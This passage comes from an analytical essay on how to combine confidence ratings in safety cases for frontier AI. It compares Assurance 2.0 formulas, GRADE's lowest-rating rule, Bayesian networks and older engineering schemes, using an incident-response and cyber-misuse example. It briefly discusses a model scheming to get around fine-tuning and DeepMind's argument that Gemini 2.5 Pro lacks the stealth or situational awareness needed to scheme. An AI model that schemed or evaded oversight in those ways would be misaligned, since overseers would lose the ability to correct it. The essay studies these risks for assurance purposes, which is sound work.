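P(all three) = P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(removal, given detection and revision)

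The chain rule lets us multiply the subclaims' probabilities without assuming that the events are independent, because each subclaim is worded to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. The revision subclaim covers what happens after staff detect an attack, and the removal subclaim covers what happens after they find that the top claim no longer holds.

The people supplying the figures must also treat each one as conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may serve all three steps. An assessor estimating removal should therefore picture a company whose monitoring and revision have just worked, which is probably better run than average.

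The product is the exact probability that every step meets its own deadline, but the claim is only that the system will be offline within seven days. If detection took two days, revision three and removal one, the system would be offline in six days even though detection was late, so confidence in the claim could be somewhat higher than 21.8%. However, the claim also depends on a sideclaim that no time passes between the steps. Barrett and colleagues gave that sideclaim 80%, which lowers the product to 17.4%.

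The choice of rule also affects which fixes seem worthwhile. If the company made removal certain, perhaps by giving an outside body the power to shut the system down, the product of the ratings would rise from 21.8% to 38.9%, but the lowest rating would still be 48%. An executive who looked only at the lowest rating would see no benefit.

### Seven parts at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues did this work for a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, to see how well Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases, would work for frontier AI. Assessors using the method start with the logic of the argument, then search for defeaters, and then judge whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. They attach probabilities only after these steps.

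The team had no human experts available to supply those probabilities, so it tried a panel of language models. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The 50 "experts" were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. They went through up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close enough. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed least.

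The team first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, posted after the model's training cutoff. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, although the human forecasters had seen more recent news. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold up. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning.

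When the team repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates varied little, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. That makes the method reproducible, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Unlike the Metaculus questions, the defeaters had no known answers. The figures of 48%, 81% and 56% were also produced without the panel.

The study's main result can be calculated without a panel. The seven-day argument has seven parts that need a probability: three pieces of evidence, a sideclaim for each, and the sideclaim about delays. If all seven have the same probability *p*, the product method gives 95% confidence overall when *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* must be 99.27%. With the sum of doubts, 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* must be 99.29%. The two methods nearly agree because small doubts rarely coincide. Barrett and colleagues thought 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach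 for any part of this argument, which is only a fragment of a safety case. By the product method, a case with 70 such parts would need about 99.93% for each to reach 95% overall.

Even 95% may be too little when the possible harm is catastrophic. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the effect of doubt about the argument itself:

overall risk = P(argument is right) × risk if it is right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if it is wrong

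Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event at 1 in 10 million, and reviewers are 95% confident that the case is right. Suppose also that the chance is 1 in 1,000 if the case is wrong. The overall yearly risk is then about 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the totals are more useful for comparing options than for measuring safety. For example, they considered two defeaters: novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks in the past, and executives might ignore the shutdown procedure under commercial pressure. They estimated that refuting the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. The first is therefore the better one to work on, even for readers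 who doubt the 17% figure.

The study also proposes a score for ranking defeaters. It adds the probability that a defeater will hold up to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then divides the total by the effort required. The score is flawed because the probabilities are so much larger than the gains that the gains barely affect it. The first defeater scores 1.38 and the second 0.85, but if refuting the first brought no gain, it would still score 1.25 and rank first.

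### Four ways to support a claim

When Barrett and colleagues did their study, Assurance 2.0 offered only the product and the sum of doubts. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either for general use. Both methods produce figures that fall at every step up the argument, so the top claim always has very low confidence. Both also largely ignore how the argument works. A second, independent test of the same safeguard should make a reviewer more confident, but either method lowers the total when that test is added.

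Their new method starts from the ways a claim could be false, which they call concerns. Confidence in the claim depends on how much of the total concern the subclaims together remove, which depends on whether they address the same concerns, separate ones, or successive steps.

The table applies each formula to their common example, three subclaims with confidence *c* of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and therefore doubt *d* of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. It also includes the lowest-rating rule, which comes from GRADE, for comparison.

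| Method | Formula | When it is exact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃), or 0 if that is negative | All the subclaims are necessary, and no two fail together | 0.55 |
| Product | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ | All are necessary and independent | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | *c*₁ × (*c*₂ given the first) × (*c*₃ given the first two) | Each subclaim builds on the ones before | 0.761 |
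| Lowest rating | Smallest *c* | All are necessary, and the others hold whenever the weakest does | 0.8 |
| Partitioned | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ | Each subclaim covers a separate share *w* of the concerns | 0.865 |
| Contained | Largest *c* | The strongest subclaim removes every concern that the others do | 0.9 |
| Diverse | 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ | The subclaims remove concerns independently | 0.997 |

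The same three figures give a doubt of 45% under one formula and 0.3% under another, so the choice of formula matters far more than whether the first subclaim is rated 0.9 or 0.88. That choice also gives a developer a reason to describe its subclaims as diverse, so reviewers should ask for evidence of how the subclaims are related as well as for each one.

The incident-response argument is **cumulative**. In the common example, Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the second subclaim has a probability of 0.89 if the first is true, and the third has a probability of 0.95 if the first two are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, or about 0.761. This is higher than the product of their unconditional probabilities because success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

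Subclaims are **partitioned** when each covers its own part of the problem, such as a different hazard or operating condition. The assessor multiplies the confidence in each subclaim by that subclaim's share of the concerns, then adds the results. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, this could be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.865. Bloomfield and Rushby print this result, but their working swaps the last two confidence figures, which gives 0.86.

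A weighted average suits the question of whether a delivery robot will cope with whatever weather it meets on a given day, but not the question of whether it can cope with sun, rain and snow. Confidence that it can cope with all three cannot exceed confidence that it can cope with the worst of them, so a combined rating of 0.865 is impossible when one subclaim has only 0.8. Averaging is even riskier with attackers, because an attacker who can choose between three routes will take the least protected one. Nearly all the weight then belongs on that route, and the average falls towards the lowest rating.

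**Diverse** subclaims give separate reasons to believe the same thing. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a developer wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that should never run. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods miss problems independently, both miss the same problem only 0.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.1), so confidence rises to 99.5%.

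This formula can overstate confidence, because confidence after seeing evidence includes whatever confidence people had before. If assessors were already 90% sure that the program had no unreachable code, and static analysis leaves them at 90%, the analysis has provided no new information and the combined figure should stay at the 95% from testing. If static analysis instead raised their confidence from 50% to 90%, the two results together would justify about 99.4%, close to what the formula gives. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors are supposed to guard against this error by first checking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

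The method also multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim, which in this example is that testing and static analysis are diverse enough. If that confidence is 90%, the total falls from 99.5% to just under 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But the total is now below the 95% from testing alone, so the developer could raise it by deleting the static analysis. This happens because multiplying counts a failed sideclaim as leaving no support, even though the testing would still provide some.

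If assessors can't show that two lines of evidence are independent, they can treat the weaker one as contained in the stronger and use the higher figure, which is 0.9 in the common example. Bloomfield and Rushby see little other use for this formula. Assumptions about overlap can make a large difference when confidence is low. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% if they are independent. The true figure could be as low as 49% if they remove the same concerns, or as high as 98% if they remove entirely different ones.

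### Shared causes

Real subclaims often fall between complete independence and complete overlap, and a Bayesian network can represent this partial dependence. The network is a diagram in which each uncertain fact is a node, arrows show which facts influence which others, and a table for each node gives its probability under every combination of influences.

Suppose there is an even chance that a company's response team is well staffed. Each of three steps works 90% of the time if it is and 50% of the time if it is not, which averages to 70%. If the steps were independent, the chance that all three work would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The network gives 43%, because the steps all depend on staffing and so tend to succeed or fail together.

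A shared cause has the opposite effect on safeguards that back each other up. If the company instead had three monitors, any of which could stop an attack alone, assuming independence would give a 97.3% chance that at least one worked. With the shared staffing problem, the chance is 93.7%, so the risk that all three fail is more than twice what that assumption implies.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks for steps with complicated dependencies and simple formulas elsewhere. In their example, a flawed specification can lead to both a faulty program and a faulty oracle, the reference used to judge whether test results are correct. The faulty program may then pass its tests. They calculate that checking in advance whether the specification is testable would cut a faulty program's chance of passing from 33% to 13%. The input probabilities in their report give about 14% and 8% instead, but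 the check helps either way. They stress that they chose the numbers arbitrarily and that the exercise is valuable mainly because it makes people think about dependencies. Software cannot work out these dependencies because a safety case does not record how its subclaims influence one another.

### Too generous and too harsh

The lowest-rating rule gives too high a rating when a top claim has many necessary subclaims. If it needs ten independent subclaims to be true and each has 95% confidence, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, but the rule gives 95%. If nobody knows how the ten are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the rule gives the top of that range.

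The rule is too harsh when one good argument would be enough. DeepMind's scheming argument, for example, needed Gemini 2.5 Pro to lack only stealth or situational awareness, not both. Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 60% confident that it lacks the necessary awareness. The rule gives 60%, the lowest figure, but the reviewer should be at least 70% confident that the model lacks one or the other, and 88% confident if the two are independent.

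The two claims are probably not independent, because the evidence for both came from proxy tasks, as Barrett and colleagues note in a 2026 paper. If such tasks underestimate one ability, they may well underestimate the other, which would put the combined figure closer to 70% than to 88%.

The worked table has the same structure, because its three subclaims serve as backups for one another. If the model really is too weak, the company doesn't need the monitoring, so the overall rating should start at the moderate rating for ability rather than the very low rating for monitoring, which the lowest-rating rule would give. With a stronger model, the company could no longer use the ability subclaim and would have to rely on the other two, which are rated low and very low.

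### Why the rule works better in medicine

Schünemann and colleagues' reason for the lowest-rating rule supports only an upper limit on the overall certainty, like the 48% for the seven-day claim, but the rule treats that limit as the overall certainty itself.

In medicine this usually does little harm. A panel weighs a drug's effects on stroke and bleeding as parallel outcomes, and being wrong about bleeding does not make it wrong about stroke. A recommendation can also survive a mistake about one outcome. For example, the recommendation for statins could stand even if they turned out not to prevent coronary deaths. In a chain, the whole response fails if any step fails. If nobody detects the attack, the company's ability to shut the system down quickly does not help.

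GRADE also keeps reviewers from rating evidence too harshly when several lines of it bear on one outcome. Reviewers combine all the studies of stroke before rating the evidence on stroke, rather than rating each trial separately and keeping the lowest rating. A second good trial can therefore make the result more precise.

Some medical claims also depend on a chain of evidence. A screening programme prevents deaths only if the test finds the disease early, patients then receive treatment, and early treatment works better than late treatment. Norris criticises GRADE for having no general method for rating such chains, with two exceptions. Outside these exceptions, reviewers tend to call the whole chain "indirect" and rate it low or very low, even if there is high-certainty evidence for every link. Norris would rate each link with GRADE and then make one overall judgement, and she says the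 US Preventive Services Task Force already has effective methods for doing this in screening.

One exception is network meta-analysis, which compares two treatments through trials of each against a third. The other, diagnostic tests, is closer to AI safety. Studies of a test's accuracy start at high certainty in GRADE, but accuracy matters to patients only if it leads to better care. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of two scans for kidney stones. CT finds stones that an older X-ray method misses, but these are smaller and more likely to pass without treatment. The evidence that CT is more accurate is good, but nobody knows whether patients are much better off. A recommendation that relies on accuracy alone therefore usually ends up with low certainty.

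A model's score on hacking exercises is similar to a medical test's accuracy, because the reader still has to work out what the score implies about real attacks. For tests, *GRADE guidelines 22* recommends that panels draw a framework of the actions that follow a result and their consequences. The drawing requires no numbers, but a panel that has the data can add a decision model with probabilities. The overall certainty may then be that of the weakest critical step, as under the lowest-rating rule, but the drawing also shows how many other steps there are.

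Sometimes researchers can test the whole chain at once, so they don't have to combine separate ratings for accuracy, diagnosis and treatment. In trials of a blood test for heart failure, researchers assigned emergency patients with breathing trouble to have the test or not. Patients who had the test spent less time in hospital, at lower cost, with no increase in deaths.

### Why ratings cannot be multiplied

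GRADE defines its four levels in words. In the version for public health panels, high certainty means a low likelihood that the true effect is substantially different from what the research found, and low certainty means a high likelihood. The levels are ordered, so a rater can pick the lowest or the highest, but multiplying or averaging them would require knowing how far apart they are.

Assigning numbers to the levels does not solve this, because the choice of numbers can decide which chain is rated higher. Suppose one chain has two moderate links and another has one high and one low link. If high means 95%, moderate 85% and low 60%, the first chain is better, at 72% against 57%. If the levels mean 98%, 70% and 55%, the second is better, at 54% against 49%. Both sets of numbers follow GRADE's order, and its definitions give no reason to prefer either.

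A low certainty rating also does not mean that the claim is probably false. Someone who converted the "very low" rating for monitoring in the worked table to 10% would be claiming that the monitoring probably fails, which the evidence does not show.

Some methods distinguish thin evidence from low probability. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies one of them, Subjective Logic, to safety cases. Subjective Logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and has rules for combining opinions. One success in two drills and 100 successes in 200 both suggest a success rate of 50%, but the first leaves far more uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby think the method fits safety cases badly because assessors should have dealt with defeaters, the reasons for disbelief, before they calculate anything. Subjective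 Logic also requires numbers that GRADE's levels do not provide.

### Combining ratings in words

Barrett and colleagues favour numbers, but when they built a safety case for an invented robotics company in their 2026 paper, they gave no confidence figures because the case was still too immature. A rater in that position can still say how the subclaims fit together, and can do so before rating them so that the ratings do not influence that judgement.

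When every subclaim is necessary, the rater can cap the chain's rating at the lowest subclaim rating, then consider whether the other weak links lower it further. Suppose the rater gives detection a low rating because attackers have stayed hidden for weeks in the past, removal a low rating because executives may hesitate, and revision a moderate rating. The two low ratings have unrelated causes, so either step could fail without the other, and "very low" would be a fair rating for the whole chain. If both were low only because they relied on the same poorly run drill, the rater could count that problem once and leave the chain at low. GRADE already lets reviewers lower a rating by one level for several small concerns together, and this method would extend that judgement from one body of evidence to a chain.

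When subclaims describe safeguards that back each other up, the rater can start from the highest rating. Raising it further would require evidence that what defeats one safeguard would not also defeat the next. When subclaims cover separate hazards, it is better to report each rating separately, and to use the lowest as the overall rating if an attacker can choose among the hazards. Sideclaims need ratings too, because even the best evidence about three steps does not help if the list of steps is incomplete.

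Small doubts need counting as well. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish concerns that would be negligible in any number from minor ones that could add up. Their example of the second kind is warnings from a program checker that people have to review by hand, where ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. A safety case could set a limit in advance for each kind of minor doubt.

The company could also test the whole response, as the heart failure trials did. It could stage an attack without warning anyone and measure the time until the system, or a copy of it, is offline. Ten successes in ten such drills would show with 95% confidence that the response works at least 74% of the time under similar conditions. This would be direct evidence about the seven-day claim, with no ratings to combine. Detection would remain the hardest part to test, because the people staging the drill can only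 use attacks that someone has already thought of.

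## Earlier confidence ratings in engineering safety cases

Engineers were rating individual claims in safety cases by the early 2000s, long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model. They built on the older practice in safety standards of requiring more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

### Graded levels in safety standards

Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, describes how three of these standards assign levels.

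| Standard | Covers | Levels | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | E to A | The effect of a failure, from none on safety (E) to several deaths (A) |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial electronic safety systems | 1 to 4 | How reliable a safety function must be; level 4 goes with 1 dangerous failure in 100 million to 1 billion hours |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | A to D | How severe and how likely the harm is, and whether the vehicle stays controllable |

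The level then determines how much work the developers must do. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. At each level, IEC 61508 recommends some activities and highly recommends others. Developers who skip a highly recommended activity must justify the omission to the safety assessors. Carmakers analyse each part as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, so they cannot use a promised safeguard to argue for a lower level.

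Graydon points out that such a level expresses how much confidence people need in the system, how much they need in a component, and roughly how much the evidence provides. Someone who hears that a brake controller is "level D" may assume that the evidence is strong enough for the car. GRADE avoids this confusion because its levels describe only the evidence.

In *A Pragmatic Approach to Reasoning about the Assurance of Safety Arguments*, Weaver, Fenn and Kelly (2004) questioned the assumption that components developed to a higher level are less prone to critical failures. A team can complete every required activity and still test for the wrong thing. Weaver, Fenn and Kelly proposed assessing the safety argument itself, and illustrated this with an aerospace case.

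### Safety Assurance Levels

Weaver's scheme gives each claim and each item of evidence a Safety Assurance Level, which in his examples runs from 1 (weakest) to 4 (strongest). Developers first set a target for the top claim, based on how severe the consequences would be if it were false. They then use that target to set targets for the subclaims and the evidence. Once they have the evidence, they check whether each part has reached its target, working up from the evidence to the top claim.

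GRADE has no such targets. A panel assesses how certain the evidence is and then decides what to recommend. Targets would suit safety cases because a company under pressure to release a product cannot quietly lower a standard it has already written down. In the chatbot example, the company would have had to decide before its one rehearsal how strong the evidence for account closures needed to be.

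The scheme gives less guidance on how to assign the levels. Weaver listed things to consider, such as known faults in the evidence, the competence of the people who prepared it and the quality of their tools, but left the method to future work. Graydon found that later researchers had developed these ideas without producing a validated, repeatable procedure. GRADE's fixed list of reasons for lowering a rating would fill some of this gap.

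Weaver also published tables for combining levels. In one, two sufficiently different subclaims at level 3 support a claim at level 4. He offered no evidence that the tables were right and called them "only a reflection of a possible SAL decomposition approach". He had rejected Bayesian networks, partly because they require a conditional probability for every link between claims and because their probability tables obscure the argument.

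### A verdict joined to a confidence level

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, ask assessors to judge each fact, assumption and inference in an argument as acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable. Assessors also rate their confidence in that decision on a six-level scale from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". Only 21 of the 24 possible combinations are distinct, because an assessor with no confidence has no reason to prefer one decision to another.

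The decision depends on the balance of evidence for and against the claim, and the confidence depends on how much evidence is missing. One example is the claim that devices supplying data to a health service comply with the European directive on medical devices. If the evidence shows that the devices comply but nobody has formally certified them, the assessor might choose "with very high confidence acceptable". If substantial but incomplete evidence shows that they fail one significant requirement, the assessor might choose "with high confidence opposable".

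The calculations behind these words use Dempster-Shafer theory. Ordinary probability divides all of an assessor's belief between true and false, but Dempster-Shafer theory allows some of it to remain uncommitted. Suppose a blurry camera is pointed at a traffic light, and the evidence assigns 0.5 to red, 0.1 to yellow, 0.2 to "red or yellow", and 0.2 to "any colour". The *belief* in red is 0.5, the amount that supports red specifically. The *plausibility* of red is 0.9, because only 0.1 counts against it. Better evidence could shift the 0.4 between these two values towards red or away from it.

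Cyra and Górski convert the two judgements into these quantities. If *c* is confidence and *d* is the decision, each on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

belief = *c* × *d*

plausibility = 1 − *c* × (1 − *d*)

The results below assume that the steps on each scale are equally far apart.

| Assessment | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With very high confidence acceptable | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
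| For sure tolerable | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| With high confidence opposable | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lack of confidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A GRADE rating resembles only the confidence half of this scale. That is enough in medicine, where readers see the estimated effect beside the rating, such as "6 fewer clots per 1,000" with "low certainty". Many safety claims have no such estimate. If a company reports only that it rates its evidence on monitoring "very low", readers cannot tell whether the few records it has are reassuring or alarming. A GRADE-style scheme for safety cases should therefore also state whether the evidence supports the claim or counts against it.

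Cyra and Górski estimated the spacing between the steps from an experiment with 31 master's students, rather than assuming the steps were equally spaced. After a two-hour lecture, each student judged the conclusions of five simple arguments under ten sets of assumptions. The researchers then chose the spacing that best reproduced the students' answers. They used 24 questionnaires after excluding some students, including one who had cheated and others whose answers seemed unreasonable.

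*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that when students answered the same question twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the scale. The method's answers differed from theirs by 0.66 to 1.10 steps, so it agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with themselves. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Graydon and Holloway object that the researchers seem to have used the same answers to calibrate and test the method, and that the students may have judged the arguments wrongly. Excluding students with odd answers would also have improved the apparent fit.

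Fine-grained confidence scales may not be worth the effort. *Supporting assurance by evidence based argument services*, which deals with the same kind of argument, describes some applications that use only three values: accept, partially accept and reject.

### Separate confidence arguments

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing a safety argument, which gives reasons to believe the system is safe, and a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the safety argument's structure and evidence. They write that engineers had traditionally mixed the two, and that separating them makes both clearer and helps keep out unnecessary evidence.

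In the procedure Graydon describes, developers check each claim for "assurance deficits", or ways the evidence or reasoning might fall short. They fix the deficits they cannot accept. In the confidence argument, they record the reasoning behind the claim, how thoroughly they searched for deficits, and why the remaining ones are acceptable.

In the chatbot's safety argument, the company would cite the rehearsal as evidence that staff close accounts in time. In the confidence argument, it would have to disclose that staff knew the rehearsal was coming and explain why that does not matter, which it probably could not do. GRADE reviewers explain in a footnote why they lowered a rating, but they do not have to explain why anyone should proceed despite the problem.

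Goodenough and colleagues proposed a shorter version, in which developers claim to have eliminated every defeater for a given step. Readers can express confidence as a count, such as "3 of 4 defeaters eliminated". Graydon warns that the count includes only the defeaters somebody has thought of, so it can be high even when the claim is probably false.

Confidence arguments can also become very long. One method that Graydon and Holloway examined requires at least 51 diagram elements for each item of evidence, and a large safety case may cite evidence thousands of times. A rating with a one-line reason takes much less work to write and read.

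### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. The two researchers reproduced each method's published example where they could, then varied it to see whether the results still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules where possible, so that a method's defenders could not easily accuse them of misusing it.

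They found counterexamples to nine methods. The other three did not pass the test, since two had no worked example they could reproduce and the third had one they could not usefully vary.

A method by Ayoub and colleagues averages the confidence scores for separate hazards. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards, where engineers had mathematically proved that 20 were eliminated and had tested for the other one. The top claim scored 0.801. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the software that checked one of the proofs, so the proof showed nothing about its hazard. That hazard's score fell from 0.8 to 0.05, but the top claim's score fell only to 0.765, and the argument would still pass. It would also pass if operating records showed that the tested hazard was occurring far more often than its limit allowed.

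Average confidence depends on how engineers divide up the hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If someone splits the stronger subclaim into ten, each still with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9%, even though the system and the evidence have not changed.

Graydon and Holloway show the reverse effect by merging 19 of the 21 hazards into one. They report that the score falls from 0.765 to 0.079, but they appear to have divided the total for the three remaining hazards by 21. The method's formula gives 0.555, which would probably still pass. The criticism still holds, because a second method they tested has the same weakness. Merging nine of ten hazards lowers its score from 1.85 to 1.25, on a scale from −2 to 2.

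Zhao and colleagues used a Bayesian network to assess the claim that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list is complete to 0.1%, and confidence that the system is safe fell only to 86.4%. Someone who is almost sure that the list is incomplete should not be that confident in the system's safety.

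The cause is a table inside the network, which Zhao and colleagues themselves described as "very arbitrary". Under it, an incomplete list can undermine the argument only if more hazard information is obtainable, and then only one time in five.

Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite weakness when every hazard matters, because it multiplies many small doubts together. Graydon and Holloway tested it on 20 hazards. They assumed complete confidence that the developers had dealt with four of them, very high confidence for 13, and high confidence for three. The method rated the system acceptable only "with very low confidence". The rating was the same when they assumed certainty that 19 hazards had been dealt with and almost no evidence that the last had been, though a decision-maker would want to distinguish these cases.

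A checklist can also produce high confidence from bad evidence. To judge whether a list of hazards is trustworthy, Nair and colleagues ask, among other things, whether there are records of the engineers' training and information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two hopelessly incompetent engineers with complete records. The answer to every question would be yes, because a record of incompetence is still information about competence. GRADE partly avoids this problem by requiring reviewers to judge how serious each flaw is, but reviewers could still treat its criteria as a checklist.

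The calculations also need inputs that nobody can supply reliably. Graydon describes a study in which 12 experts estimated how likely a system was to fail, discussed their answers and then revised them. Three gave it a very high failure rate, and the averages for the other nine still seemed to differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Only two of the methods had been tested on people, Cyra and Górski's in the student experiment and Nair and colleagues' in a survey. For the survey, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about the method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Their answers show that the method is appealing but not that it works.

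Graydon and Holloway suggest three better tests for rating methods. Different people should reach similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should give similar results, and systems with higher ratings should have fewer accidents. The first test is not enough on its own, because a method that always reported "medium" would pass it. GRADE is better at getting different people to similar results than at predicting which estimates will hold.

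### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods calculate confidence in unsound arguments. In their own method, Assurance 2.0, assessors check the logic and the evidence, then look for defeaters, and only then calculate confidence. The assessors would not accept a subclaim supported by a worthless proof, and would fix the argument before averaging could hide the problem.

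They treat the completeness of the hazard list as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim. If these are 90% and 85%, confidence in the top claim is 76.5%. If confidence in the sideclaim were only 0.1%, confidence in the top claim would be 0.09%, although assessors should have rejected the argument before calculating this.

They call the splitting example contrived. If testers divided one test campaign into ten parts, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole, so the average would not jump. Their formula also weights each subclaim by its share of the concerns. If the weak subclaim covers half the concerns, it still covers half after someone splits the other subclaim, and the result stays at 72.5%. That protection depends on choosing the weights carefully. In the papers that Graydon and Holloway reviewed, every example that gave hazard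 weights used equal ones.

The reply is convincing about problems that assessors can see. If nobody notices that the proof's premises are wrong, neither the soundness check nor a confidence rating will reveal the error. Assessors must also decide how much confidence they need to call a subclaim true. The incident-response argument gave detection only 48%, so by this standard nobody should have calculated its overall confidence, although Bloomfield and Rushby used its figures to illustrate their formula.

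GRADE's lowest-rating rule handles the first two counterexamples without a soundness check. If 20 hazards have high ratings and one has a very low rating, the overall rating is very low, and splitting or merging the well-supported hazards does not change it.

The same mistake can occur inside a single subclaim. Suppose a company writes one subclaim covering all 21 hazards and rates the 21 proofs as one body of evidence. One worthless proof would fall far below the 55% or 65% of the weight at which Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating for risk of bias. Their cut-off makes sense in medicine, where the studies all estimate the same effect and good ones can compensate for a bad one, but a sound proof about one hazard cannot compensate for a worthless proof about another. Reviewers should therefore pool evidence only when it bears on the same hazard.

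If Bloomfield and Rushby's check were applied strictly, a GRADE-style scheme would add little, because few subclaims rated low could pass. The check requires that no credible new information would change the assessment, whereas a low rating means the truth may well differ substantially from what the evidence suggests. A workable compromise would be to check first that the top claim would follow if every subclaim were true, and that nobody knows of a serious unanswered defeater. The ratings could then describe the remaining uncertainty, and a company could still justify a limited release even with a low rating.

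Verbal ratings can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, which contributed to its failure. Quantitative risk estimates misled managers before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, even though engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. GRADE's levels avoid false precision, but readers may still disagree about what "moderate" means unless the safety case defines it.

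### Where GRADE's parts fit

Most parts of GRADE have a rough equivalent in a safety case.

| GRADE | Safety case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Indirectness | The step from what testers measured to what the developer claims | Safety engineers write this step out as part of the argument |
| A downgrade | A defeater that the developer has only partly answered | GRADE goes no lower than "very low", but a serious defeater should stop the case |
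| The reason for a downgrade | An entry in a confidence argument | The entry must also explain why the problem is acceptable |
| No equivalent | A sideclaim, such as "these hazards are all there are" | GRADE panels list outcomes but do not rate whether the list is complete |

In Assurance 2.0, evidence first supports a *measured* claim about what the evidence is, which in turn supports a *useful* claim about what it means for safety. For example, the measured claim "the tests reached the required coverage of the code" can support the useful claim "the program contains no unreachable code". In the worked cyber-misuse table, the measured claim was that the model completed 0 of 40 tasks, and the useful claim was about how many real attacks the model could carry out.

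Indirectness belongs to the step between the result and the claim, and its size depends on how well the result separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose a harmless model would fail the tasks 95% of the time, and a dangerous model would also fail them 40% of the time, perhaps because the testers did not draw out everything it could do. A failure is then only about 2.4 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, which is weak evidence that the model is harmless. If dangerous models failed only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 19.

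GRADE gives reviewers a fixed list of reasons to downgrade evidence, so they are less likely to overlook a common problem. Searching for defeaters is open-ended, so it can reveal problems specific to one system, such as a test network accidentally connected to the internet. Reviewers of a safety case can do both by starting with GRADE's list and then asking what else could make the claim false.

The closest thing in GRADE to a sideclaim is the empty row for an outcome that nobody has studied, but the panel never rates its certainty that it has thought of every outcome. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the judgement about completeness was the most important one. A safety case should rate completeness separately, with evidence such as who searched for hazards, what methods they used, and whether outsiders later found any they had missed.

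Bloomfield and Rushby give an example that keeps these judgements apart. An assessor is 80% confident in the measured claim about test coverage. She is 90% confident in the sideclaim, which says that the testers measured coverage on the code that actually runs and not on the source code that programmers wrote. She multiplies by another 0.95 for the inference from good coverage to the absence of unreachable code:

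0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684

Someone who forgot the sideclaim would get 0.76. The breakdown also shows what to work on. Removing all doubt about the measurement would raise the result to 0.855, while doing the same for the inference would raise it only to 0.72. The sideclaim would probably be the easiest to settle, since someone could look up which version of the code the testers used.

A reviewer cannot multiply GRADE's levels in this way but can still record the three judgements separately. An entry might read: "Measurement: moderate, because the developer ran the tests. Inference: low, because the tasks are much easier than real attacks. Sideclaim: high, because outsiders confirmed which version the testers used." The developer learns more from this entry than from a single "low".

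Practitioners may prefer to rate confidence in words rather than numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Diemert and colleagues in which practitioners doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

### What AI developers borrowed

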